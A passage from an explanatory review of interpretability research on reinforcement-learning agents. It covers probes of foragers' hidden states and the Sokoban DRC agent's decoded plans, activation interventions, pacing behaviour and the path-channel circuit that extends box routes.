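A better test would hide the energy level from the agent and then probe for low energy. Giving the agents a neutral energy reading barely affected their success, but the preprint gives no low-energy score for that condition. A high score would be evidence of memory rather than anticipation, since the target is the agent's present energy. Evidence of anticipation would require the hidden state to predict a later shortage better than the present energy and its usual rate of decline do.

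### Switching off parts of the agents

The author also changed eleven mechanisms in the trained agents without retraining them. The table shows the average change in the success rate and in the ROC-AUC for future events. In the last column, a drop of more than 0.1 in success counts as a change in behaviour, and a drop of more than 0.02 in ROC-AUC, the author's own threshold, counts as a change in prediction.

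| Change | Success | Event ROC-AUC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane state no longer carries over | −0.447 | −0.020 | Behaviour |
| Spiking temperature set to 1.00 | −0.408 | −0.071 | Both |
| Contact sensor set to zero | −0.373 | −0.042 | Both |
| All traces set to zero | −0.313 | −0.091 | Both |
| Currents between units removed | −0.246 | −0.052 | Both |
| Traces set to zero and state reset | −0.240 | −0.076 | Both |
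| State reset at every step | −0.214 | −0.029 | Both |
| Allostatic modulation off | −0.038 | −0.024 | Prediction |
| Contact trace set to zero | −0.028 | −0.059 | Prediction |
| Rhythmic gating off | −0.022 | −0.012 | Neither |
| Energy reading made neutral | −0.008 | −0.021 | Prediction |

Setting the traces to zero had the largest effect on event prediction. It lowered the average of the three event scores by 0.091, from 0.609 in the unaltered agents to about 0.52, which is close to chance. Resetting the networks' own state at every step, which leaves the traces as their only memory, lowered the average only to about 0.58. Most of the event information therefore seems to come from the current inputs, including the traces, rather than from the state the network carries over.

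Resetting the state still reduced the success rate by 0.214, so the agents did use their own memory, but it is unclear what for. The author's changes remove whole mechanisms, and an agent may fail because it has lost the memory of a resource, its intended direction or the conditions under which it learned to act. A recurrent network that has always received traces may also perform badly when the author removes them. Training a GRU without traces from the start would show whether it can develop an equivalent memory by itself, but the author leaves this comparison to future work.

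The results for early prediction of success are less consistent. Success and its predictability both fell in only 13 of 55 combinations of agent and change. With the traces set to zero, this happened in none of the five agents, even though event prediction dropped sharply. The author notes that a damaged agent can become easier to predict by failing in the same way every time, so better prediction does not always mean a better internal representation.

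A more precise intervention would alter one represented quantity and test for a specific effect on behaviour. Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025) tried this in *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, using simulated foragers that share food patches. When the researchers removed the patches, the foragers gathered together, and more closely when they had little stored food. In tests with two foragers, the researchers found hidden units that responded to stored food. Holding these units at values that represent low reserves made the foragers gather sooner. The policy receives the stored amount as an input, so the experiment shows that the agent uses a hidden-state signal about its present reserves. A similar experiment could test a signal about a coming threat.

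### Foragers that cannot observe their hunger

Predicting low energy is a better test of memory when the agent has no energy reading. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) trained agents to find food and avoid poison in a three-dimensional world. The reward on each frame was the agent's satiety, which fell steadily and also changed when the agent ate. Some agents received their satiety as an input, while others saw only the scene in front of them.

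A linear regression predicted each agent's value estimate from its satiety and the time until its next meal. In feedforward agents without a satiety input, value estimates were unrelated to satiety but closely related to the time until the next meal. These agents had no memory, so they must have relied on food they could see. A network can therefore carry information about a coming meal without remembering or planning anything.

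In GRU agents without the satiety input, satiety did predict value. These agents must have estimated their hunger from earlier observations, so this result is clearer evidence of memory than the low-energy decoding in the grid task. Yet they wasted more food than the feedforward agents by eating when they were nearly full. Agents with a satiety input often paused in front of food and ate it later. The GRU agents' estimate of hunger affected their value output but did not lead them to save food in this way.

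Satiety and the time until the next meal together explained about three quarters of the variance in value for the feedforward agents with a satiety input, but only a moderate share for the recurrent agents. Sokoloski and colleagues conclude that the recurrent agents responded to more than hunger and the immediate presence of food. They did not identify the other variables, which could include food the agent had seen earlier or the growing proportion of poison as the agent eats the good food. The recurrent agents' value estimates also changed more smoothly over time. An estimate that averages over recent frames would fit a countdown to the next meal less well, even if it contained no new information about the environment.

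## Plans for future moves in a Sokoban agent

In the foraging tasks, a hidden state could predict later events simply because it stored something the agent could no longer see. Sokoban largely removes this complication because the agent sees the whole board at every step and the rules involve no chance. The agent needs no memory to know its situation, but finding a solution is still hard. If a simple probe can read later moves from the hidden state but not from the board, the network has probably already worked out part of the solution.

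### Why one push can lose a level

The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 grid with walls. The agent moves one square at a time, and moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. The agent cannot pull boxes, and nothing moves if a wall or another box is in the way.

The agent has to stand to the left of a box to push it right. A box in the top left corner has walls above it and to its left, so the agent can never get into position to push it right or down. The box stays there for the rest of the episode, and unless the corner is a target, the agent can no longer solve the level.

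A push can be a mistake even when it puts a box on a target. Suppose one target is at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. If the agent fills the entrance first, it can never reach the far box. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it places and another 10 for completing the level, so this push earns 1 immediately and forfeits the 10.

### A hidden state with the layout of the board

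Guez and colleagues designed the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) to study model-free planning, so they deliberately used general-purpose components and did not build in a planning algorithm. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is laid out as a grid. The agent that Bush and colleagues analysed has 32 memory cells for every square of the board in each layer, or 2,048 per layer. The network updates each square's cells using the values in the surrounding 3 × 3 block, with the same weights everywhere on the board. It also feeds a summary of the whole layer into each update, so distant squares can influence one another quickly.

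An ordinary recurrent network updates its hidden state once per observation. The DRC updates it $N$ times:

$$s_{t,0} = s_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t,n} = f(i_t, s_{t,n-1}), \qquad s_t = s_{t,N}$$

Here $i_t$ is the encoded board, and each internal update $n$ is called a tick. The main agent is a DRC(3,3), which has three layers and three ticks per move. The top layer's output goes back into the bottom layer at the next tick, so information can pass through nine layers before the agent acts. Bush and colleagues trained this agent for 250 million steps, and it then solved 97.3% of unseen levels from the standard test set.

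### Thinking steps and pacing

In the 2019 study, the agent benefited from extra computing time in the form of thinking steps. The researchers make the agent stand still at the start of a level, so its hidden state keeps updating while the board stays the same. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues examined the effect more closely in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They trained a DRC(3,3) for 2 billion steps and found that six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points. This is a net figure, because the agent also failed some levels that it had solved without thinking steps.

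The thinking steps mainly prevented early mistakes. Without them, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in the levels that it needed them to solve.

Bush and colleagues tested their agent on levels like the corridor example above, with corridors of four lengths. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps for a corridor of length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14. Each additional four squares of corridor required about one more thinking step, or three ticks. A search that works backwards from the far end would produce this pattern, but so would any process in which information spreads a few squares per tick.

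The agent also gives itself extra time to compute. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box, usually within the first five steps of a level. Each step carries a penalty, so we would expect training to remove these loops unless the extra hidden-state updates gained the agent enough reward to offset the penalties.

Several experiments support that explanation. Six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent's path was unchanged for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the agent with an option to stand still at a lower penalty than moving. Standing still then replaced many of the loops, while the total time the agent spent looping or standing still stayed roughly the same.

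These results show that the agent benefits from more computation before it pushes a box, but not what that computation produces. The researchers used probes to find out.

### Two maps of later moves

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning network would attach its intended moves to individual squares. They defined two properties of each square:

- **Agent approach direction** is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square.
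- **Box push direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each property can be up, down, left, right or never. The researchers found the correct labels by watching the rest of the episode. If the agent later pushes a box two squares right and then one square down, the three squares that the box leaves have the labels right, right and down, which trace the box's route when drawn as arrows.

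The smallest probe receives only the 32 memory cells for one square in one layer, and a larger one receives the cells for a 3 × 3 block. The baseline probes receive the same squares of the visible board. The table gives macro F1 scores, calculated by averaging the reported scores for the five classes.

| Input to the probe | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
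| Board, 3 × 3 block | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Layer 3, 3 × 3 block | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The one-square baseline's only input is whether the square contains a wall, a box, a target or the agent, so its low score is unsurprising. The memory cells for the same square contain much more information about what will happen there. Widening the probe to a 3 × 3 block improves the board baseline far more than it improves the hidden-state probe, which suggests that the network stores the label for each square mostly at that square.

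This baseline is weaker than the present-state baseline described earlier because its probe receives only part of the board. But even a linear probe of the whole board could not compute most solutions. The comparison shows that the network has made later moves easy to decode, not that the hidden state contains information missing from the board.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found similar maps on harder levels. Their box-direction probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. This exceeds the effective horizon of 33 steps, but a reward 50 steps away still has 22% of its weight, so the bonus of 10 for completing a level is worth about 2.2 at that distance.

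### Moves stored by place

Decoders with a fixed time offset, like those in the ForageWorld study, did much worse. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action 1 to 10 steps ahead from an entire layer. These probes beat the board baseline only slightly, even though they had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes.

The hidden state can contain a route without specifying when the agent will follow each part of it. For example, it might contain the routes of two boxes but not which box the agent will push first, so a probe could not reliably predict the agent's action six steps ahead. Poor predictions at a fixed number of steps ahead are therefore weak evidence that an agent has no plan. In the foraging studies, decoders that made such predictions could have missed plans stored by location.

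The maps are also incomplete as plans, because they give only the next crossing of each square and not the order in which the agent will move the boxes. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained another probe to identify the next box, and it reached an F1 score of 0.74. The hidden state therefore contains some information about order, though probes recovered it less reliably than they recovered the box routes.

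### How the decoded plan changes between ticks

Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps in each of 1,000 episodes and decoded both maps after each of the 15 ticks. The maps became more accurate over the 15 ticks in all three layers. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also found that the decoded box routes grew longer.

Accuracy here means agreement with what the agent later does. It could rise because the network finds a better solution, or because it settles on one route, good or bad. The agent solves additional levels after thinking steps, which is evidence that at least some of the changes are improvements.

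Pacing has a similar effect on the decoded plan. In hard levels, the F1 score for box routes was 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at the same time step in other episodes. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 points per step elsewhere. The faster rise fits the idea that pacing gives the agent time to plan, although a less accurate plan also has more room to improve.

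Bush and colleagues also compared copies of the agent from the first 50 million steps of training. Copies with more accurate maps tended to gain more from thinking steps. This is weaker evidence of a connection, because many abilities improve together early in training.

### Signs of search from both ends

To see how a plan develops, Bush and colleagues drew the decoded box routes after successive ticks in levels they had designed for the purpose. Some routes grew from a box towards a target, others grew from a target back towards a box, and often the two parts met in the middle. Several routes could grow during the same tick, since the network updates every square at once. The researchers conclude that this resembles a parallel form of bidirectional search, which searches from the start and the goal at the same time.

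Sokoban suits this method because boxes and targets provide obvious starting points. Searching from both ends can also save work. If a route has ten steps and each step offers three choices, a one-sided search could have to consider $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences, while two searches of five steps involve $2 \times 3^5 = 486$. (This calculation describes ordinary search and does not measure the network's computation.)

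The network sometimes revises a route in a way that suggests it evaluates its plans. In one level, the first decoded route took a box through a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent's way to another box. A longer route replaced it a few ticks later. In other levels, the decoded plan initially sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one.

The researchers also changed the levels in ways the agent had not encountered during training. When they removed the agent from the board, the network still formed routes between boxes and targets. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found another route in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched to it in only three of five examples. The researchers suggest the network may treat some routes as finished and stop improving them.

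These examples show what the network can do but not how often it does it. They also don't establish that the network searches in the sense defined earlier, because a network could produce many of the same pictures by extending routes through free squares and deleting any that met an obstacle.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues are more cautious about concluding that the network searches. They saw it replace one plan with another, but found no sign that it held several complete plans at once and compared their values. They could predict the agent's value estimate from a whole layer with an $R^2$ of at least 0.977, but they suspect that the probe was effectively counting the squares the agent would visit. The number of thinking steps a level needed also didn't correlate with how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it. They don't rule out that the network searches with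 a different heuristic.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identifies the channels and kernels in the network that are responsible for growing routes from both ends.

### Rewriting the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent follows the decoded routes by trying to make it follow different ones. They built two sets of 200 levels, each made up of 25 designs and their rotations and reflections. Every level had a short and a long solution, and the agent normally chose the short one.

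In the "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent can take a short or a long path to the area with the boxes. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory cells at every square of the short path. They also added a direction vector at the first square of the long path until the agent stepped onto that square. In the "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes are next to targets and the fourth can be pushed along a short or a long route. The researchers made the corresponding changes to the map of box pushes.

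An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with vectors from randomly initialized probes, scaled to a similar length.

| Levels | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut | Trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent-Shortcut | Random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
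| Box-Shortcut | Trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box-Shortcut | Random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The clearest contrast is at layer 3 in the Box-Shortcut levels, where the trained vectors succeeded in 80.6% of cases and the random ones in 4.1%. Elsewhere the random vectors succeeded about 30% of the time, and their results varied widely. Almost any disturbance along the short path may sometimes make the agent avoid it.

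The researchers also tested adding only the direction vectors, without discouraging the short route. Success rates fell in both sets of levels, but much more in the Agent-Shortcut levels, so the original result there depended heavily on discouraging the short route. The Box-Shortcut levels provide better evidence that writing a new direction into the map can change the plan.

This is much stronger evidence than decoding alone, because the researchers predicted which route the agent would take after a particular change, and the agent usually took it. The agent also solved the level, which it would rarely do if the change had only disrupted the network. In the examples the paper shows, the plan decoded after four steps had changed along the rest of the long route, even though the researchers had written in only the route's first direction.

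### Replacing thinking time

The interventions so far made the agent choose a worse route. Bush and colleagues also tried to improve its play in 200 "Cutoff" levels, where pushing the nearest box onto its target blocks a corridor. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them.

In separate versions of the experiment, the researchers added a vector for the agent entering the corridor or one for pushing the nearby box out of the way. Either vector allowed the agent to solve levels without thinking steps, so adding a small part of the solution could have a similar effect to more computing time. General disruption does not easily explain this, especially as the researchers again compared the results with random vectors.

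The two vectors worked best at different layers. At layer 2, the vector for moving the agent into the corridor was highly successful, but the vector for moving the box did no better than a random one. At layer 3, the box vector was much more successful than the agent vector. The researchers suggest that the network detects conflicts between its planned moves at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, so changing the agent's path at layer 3 comes too late to affect the box.

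### Interventions in difficult levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues criticize these tests for using simple, handmade levels. They made their own changes at moments drawn from the hardest standard levels. If $p$ is the probe's vector for the desired direction, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)\,\frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}$$

This raises the probe's score $p \cdot h$ to $\alpha$ if it is below that level, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For example, if the score is 10, $\alpha$ is 30 and $\lVert p \rVert^2$ is 4, the formula adds $5p$, which raises the score by 20. The researchers also set the scores for the other classes to zero.

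Changing the direction of a box push altered the agent's behaviour as intended in 49.3% of cases. Changing the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1%, far below the success rates in the Agent-Shortcut levels. This low rate is compatible with the Agent-Shortcut results if the network first plans routes for the boxes and then fits the agent's path around them. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, either path leads to the boxes, so a new path doesn't conflict with the box routes, as it often would in a hard level. Bush and colleagues also suspect that box routes come first, partly because the decoded box routes contain fewer mistakes. However, the two teams used different agents and methods, which could account for some of the difference in success rates.

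Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues attribute many failed box interventions to the agent refusing pushes that would leave a box stuck. They therefore tried all three alternative directions at each moment and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious deadlock. The success rate rose to 82.5%, but making three attempts would raise it anyway. If each attempt had an independent 49.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. So the increase doesn't show that avoiding deadlocks explains the failures.

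When the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed and followed a better one. The network therefore keeps revising the plan in its hidden state as the agent moves, rather than computing it once and then reading it out.

### Other DRC sizes and a network without memory

The DRC's repeated ticks and grid-shaped memory might each be essential to these results. Bush and colleagues tested whether the repeated ticks were needed by studying the nine-layer agent mentioned earlier, a DRC(9,1), which updates only once per move, like an ordinary recurrent network. It solved 94.2% of unseen levels and, with five thinking steps, another 5.3% of medium levels. They could decode and alter plans in some of its layers. A DRC(1,9), with one layer and nine ticks, solved 84.9% of unseen levels and gained only 0.8% from thinking steps, but they could decode and alter its plans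 too.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also tested a DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick. A box-direction probe on this network reached an F1 score of 72.3% on medium levels but did worse at predicting moves far ahead. The agent still paced at the start of levels, and its decoded plans still improved with thinking steps. A network can therefore form a plan without repeated ticks, although they make planning more effective.

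The grid-shaped memory is harder to discount, because every DRC has it. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a summary of work by Bush and colleagues, describes this memory as especially well suited to Sokoban, where each move affects only neighbouring squares. The network can store a box's route at the squares the box crosses and extend the route by passing information between neighbours. An ordinary GRU would have to learn which units correspond to neighbouring squares.

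Both teams also trained a ResNet, a feedforward network that carries nothing over from one step to the next. Bush and colleagues used one with 24 blocks. The box routes decoded from its activations became more accurate until about the tenth block, and the decoded path of the agent itself improved until about the sixteenth. Changing the activations altered the agent's route, and this worked best in the first block. In the ResNet that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained, a probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy.

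A plan that guides behaviour therefore doesn't require a hidden state. The ResNet computes its plan from scratch at each step, and the same board always produces the same activations, so it gains nothing by standing still. Although the agent can already see the whole board, recurrent memory lets the DRC carry an unfinished plan into the next step and continue computing it.

### Limits on larger boards and conflicting boxes

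A ConvLSTM uses the same weights at every square, so its recurrent part can run on a board of any size, and only the output layers require the original dimensions. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues replaced those layers with probes that read the next action from the hidden state. The agent then solved some much larger levels, including one of 13 × 17 squares, without further training of the recurrent part. This is evidence that the hidden state contains much of what the agent needs to choose its moves.

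The agent's planning range was still limited. On boards where it had to push boxes through a long zigzag passage, it solved every level up to 15 × 15 squares but none that were larger, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

The agent could also fail in levels of a familiar size when the boxes' routes depended on each other. In one such level, it repeatedly put a box on a target, removed it and put another box there, although a second target was available. The researchers report that such failures are rare.

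### Food and ghosts in Mini Pacman

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini Pacman, which is closer to the foraging tasks than Sokoban is. The agent moves through a 13 × 13 maze, eats food on every open square and avoids ghosts that chase it. After it eats a power pill, the ghosts flee and it can eat them for the next 20 turns. New food and ghosts appear when the agent clears the maze.

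The probe for the agent's approach direction worked well in Sokoban but found little in the game with ghosts. One likely reason is that the agent has to visit nearly every square to finish a level, and the ghosts affect when and from which side it arrives. A route planned for the whole level would soon be out of date.

Probes were more successful when they predicted only the next 16 steps. A probe of a single square's memory cells could predict whether the agent would enter that square, and a probe of a 3 × 3 block could also predict the direction. The decoded squares tended to form connected paths, often leading to a power pill or a ghost the agent could eat. Large parts of these paths changed from step to step.

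These results are only preliminary evidence of a plan. Squares near the agent are much more likely to be on its path in the next 16 steps than squares across the maze, so distance from the agent would predict a good deal about the path. The one-square baseline doesn't include this distance, because its only input is the contents of the square itself. A full present-state baseline would include it.

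The researchers also did not alter the hidden state in Mini Pacman. They could have added a path towards one of two equally distant power pills and recorded which one the agent approached. The evidence for the DRC's plans in Sokoban is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its plans about food and threats.

### Predicting planning and non-planning agents

Plans inside an agent could also help people predict what it will do. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared agents that plan explicitly, agents that plan implicitly and agents that don't plan. They tested two ways to predict later actions and events, one using the agent's internal state (its plans or neuron activations) and the other running the agent in a learned model of its environment.

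The explicit plans were significantly more informative than the activations of the other two kinds of agent. Implicit planners may still have useful plans, because an explicit plan is already readable, whereas a predictor has to learn how a network's activations relate to its later moves. The Sokoban results show that the choice of probe can matter a lot, since probes for the move at a given place succeeded and probes for the move at a given time largely failed.

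Predicting actions from the agent's internal plans was also less sensitive to the quality of the learned model than running the agent forward in simulation. A simulation feeds each predicted situation into the next step, so an early error can affect everything that follows. The comparison between the two methods gave mixed results for predicting events. An event can depend on the environment as well as the agent, so even perfect knowledge of the agent's intended moves may not be enough to predict it.

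## The circuit that builds the Sokoban plan

Probes can recover the routes along which a Sokoban agent will push its boxes, but they don't show how the network computes them. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) investigates this by analysing the weights of the DRC(3,3) that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had trained for 2 billion steps. The network is small enough to inspect piece by piece. It has 1.28 million parameters, compared with 124 million in a small GPT-2 language model (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, conference slides).

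Taufeeque and colleagues published the latest version at ICLR in 2026 and changed the title to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The original subtitle referred to "a transition model and value function". In the new abstract, they claim only part of a transition model and don't mention a value function.

### Channels that mark a route

Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of these numbers taken across all the squares, so we can draw it as a map. The three layers have 96 channels in total, and the researchers inspected all of them.

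Many channels each correspond to a single direction. A strong activation in a "box down" channel marks a square from which the agent will later push a box down. A route is a chain of such marks, each pointing to the next square. The researchers call the 59 channels in the first three groups of the table "path channels".

| Group | Channels | What the channels mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Direction of a later push from the square |
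| Agent movement | 10 | Direction in which the agent will later leave the square |
| Combined path | 29 | Later movement in two or more directions |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 4 | One channel per direction |
| Next move, across the whole board | 4 | One channel per direction |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

To check the labels, the researchers fitted a linear regression that predicted each channel's activations. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.21 with the true activations when the regression used only the current contents of the squares, and 0.66 when it also used the later moves. The box channels therefore depend much more on what will happen at a square than on what is there now.

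Each direction has several channels, partly because two boxes may cross the same square at different times. If the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another down from it, a short-term channel holds "right" and a long-term channel holds "down". Once the first box has gone, "right" disappears and stops suppressing the short-term "down" channel, which takes over the stored move. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover roughly steps 10 to 50. This gives the network some information about the order of moves, which the maps decoded by Bush and colleagues lacked.

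The researchers also tested whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next. At each step, they replaced the contents of a group of channels with what the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting from an empty hidden state. This erased anything that had built up over earlier steps. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. To compare groups of equal size, they also did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the rate fell by 41.3%. Most of the unfinished plan is therefore in the path channels, but the other channels also carry something useful.

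The network relies surprisingly little on its LSTM memory cells. Replacing the cells' contents with their average at the start of every step reduced performance by 21%. Doing the same to the layers' outputs left the agent unable to solve any levels. The researchers conclude that most information passes from step to step through these outputs, which feed back into the next update.

### Extending a route square by square

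A kernel is the 3 × 3 block of weights through which one channel affects another. In simplified form, the input to the "down" channel $D$ at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$a\,[D(i-1,j) + D(i+1,j)] + b\,[R(i,j-1) + R(i+1,j)] - c\,R(i,j)$$

where $R$ is the "right" channel. The real network spreads this calculation over several layers and gates, with separate kernels for extending routes forwards and backwards.

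The terms multiplied by $a$ extend a route in a straight line. A box pushed down into this square from above may continue down, which extends the route forwards. A box pushed down from the square below may have come from this one, which extends the route backwards. The terms multiplied by $b$ add turns. A box pushed right into this square may go down next, and a box pushed right from the square below may have come down from this one. The last term makes the two push directions compete.

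The network's first layers detect boxes, targets and the agent. They mark squares leading away from a box and squares leading into a target, so a route can grow from both ends at once. Negative contributions at walls, boxes and targets stop the route from growing too far. The kernels for straight lines have larger weights than those for turns, so a route usually continues straight until something blocks it.

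This account explains why the agent failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the marks become weaker as a route gets longer. If each extension kept 80% of the previous activation, for example, 11% would remain after ten squares. Making the kernels 1.2 times as strong would raise that share to 96%, so 66% would remain after ten squares.

After the researchers multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, the agent solved zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares without further training. The original network could solve a level with a dead end at 20 × 20 squares but not at 30 × 30. The modified network solved it at sizes up to 40 × 40. A factor of 1.4 was too large for the largest version of this level: the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere became chaotic. The success at 1.2 is good evidence for the account, since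 the researchers used the account to find a weight change that repaired a known failure.

### One box and two equally short routes

For example, in a 4 × 4 room with a box at row 2, column 2 and a target at row 4, column 4, the agent can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. The table tracks the marks on both routes in a simplified version of the circuit and omits stray marks on other squares. Each pair of numbers gives a row and a column.

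| Stage | "Down" marks | "Right" marks |
|---|---|---|
| First marks | (2,2), (3,4) | (2,2), (4,3) |
| After extension | (2,2), (3,2), (2,4), (3,4) | (2,2), (2,3), (4,2), (4,3) |
| After competition | (2,2), (3,2) | (4,2), (4,3) |
| After the first push | (3,2) | (4,2), (4,3) |

At first, the box's square has marks for both directions, and the two squares next to the target have marks pointing into it. The kernels then extend each mark by one square, which completes both routes. The turn kernels strengthen the marks at (4,2) and (2,4), where the routes turn.

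The box can only move in one direction first, so the two marks at (2,2) now compete. The stronger mark suppresses the weaker one, which widens the gap. If each update doubled the gap, a lead of 0.02 would grow to 0.64 in five updates. Once "right" has been suppressed at the box's square, the rest of its route fades. After the first push, the new observation shows the box at (3,2), and the network erases the mark for that push.

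Taufeeque and colleagues observed this sequence in a level with two equally good routes. Both routes were visible by the second internal update, and the network had settled on "down" at the box's square by the sixth. It kept extending parts of the plan until the eighth. The network favors "down" in such ties because the channels for "down" reinforce themselves slightly more strongly than those for "right".

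When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. This confirms that these kernels determine which route is kept in that level, though it is a single example. The researchers also examined saved copies of the network from different stages of training and found that the pattern of competition had appeared by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through.

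### Retreating from a dead end

The kernels that extend a route can also remove it, because they pass on negative values as well as positive ones. A negative value at a wall can travel back along the route that led there and cancel its marks.

In the 20 × 20 version of the dead-end level, a route grew backwards from the target and reached a junction. It continued straight because the kernels for straight lines are stronger, then turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative values spread from the wall back towards the junction and weakened the mark for the straight route. The mark for the other route then became stronger, and the network extended that route until it met the one growing from the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall instead of retreating.

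The researchers tested this more widely in 512 levels. They looked for moments when a mark lost more than half its strength in one step, just after a neighbouring square had become negative, and made the negative value positive. This prevented 85.1% of the losses in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute the difference to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as competition between directions. The test only measured whether the neighbouring mark survived, so it doesn't show how often retreating leads the network to a better route.

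### From the route to the next move

To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, so one kernel copies marks from a "box down" channel into an "agent down" channel and shifts them up by one square. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which build a path from the agent to the place where it can start pushing.

Four more channels, one for each direction, then pick out the mark at the agent's own square. The network copies the strongest value in each of these channels to every square of the board, and its output layers use these copies to choose the next move.

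Taufeeque and colleagues tested each stage by editing channels at 10,000 moments in ordinary levels. They counted an edit as successful if it made the agent take any alternative move they were aiming for. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had used the same lenient criterion for their probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, across the board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
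| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe, for comparison | 82.5% |
| Agent probe, for comparison | 20.7% |

The two highest scores confirm how the network reads out its next move, but they provide little evidence about planning, because editing these channels is almost the same as editing the output. The box channels' score is more informative, and it is only slightly higher than the probe's, with overlapping margins of error. The agent channels did much better than the agent probe but still failed almost half the time. The researchers explain that these channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

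### What the account leaves out

The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels (22%). An appendix describes these channels as not very useful, but the main text reports that they sometimes matter, apparently more in difficult levels. They may contain parts of the plan. The correlation between the regression's predictions and their activations rose from 0.16 to 0.40 when its inputs included later moves as well as the current contents of the squares, although some of that increase could come from having more inputs.

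The kernels are also less regular than those in the simplified equation. The patterns for extending routes are clear in an average over many kernels, but most individual kernels connecting "box down" channels don't match them. The network may combine many irregular kernels to get the same effect, or the irregular kernels may have functions that the researchers haven't identified.

Some behaviour also remains unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another box, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The researchers don't know what triggers the switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change the network's route, even when the new route doesn't improve the solution.

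The main mechanisms appear to be typical of this design. Four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting weights, also had short- and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels. Most had a clear pattern of competition between directions as well. A stricter test of the account would be to build a network containing only the mechanisms it describes and see how many levels that network could solve.

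### Is it a transition model?

A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The extension kernels contain part of such a model, since they link a push down with the square below and a push right with the square to the right. The kernels and the negative values at walls together mostly restrict routes to legal moves.

A complete model of Sokoban would also predict the whole board after each push. The network has no single representation of that board and plans mostly for one box at a time. Its kernels mix the rules of the game with a preference for straight routes, whereas a transition model would describe going straight and turning without favouring either. The new abstract's phrase "part of a learned transition model" fits this evidence better than the original subtitle.

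### Is it a value function?

The strength of a mark helps determine which route survives, and dead ends weaken the marks that lead to them. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore compare these activations to a value function, although their own experiment shows that a route's strength doesn't reliably estimate future reward, as a value function would.

Researchers gave the network a starting hidden state with two partly drawn routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one, whose marks were stronger when it reached the target. Each step reduces the agent's total reward by 0.1, so the six extra pushes alone would reduce it by 0.6, and a correct value function would favour the shorter route. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, the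 network kept the shorter one.

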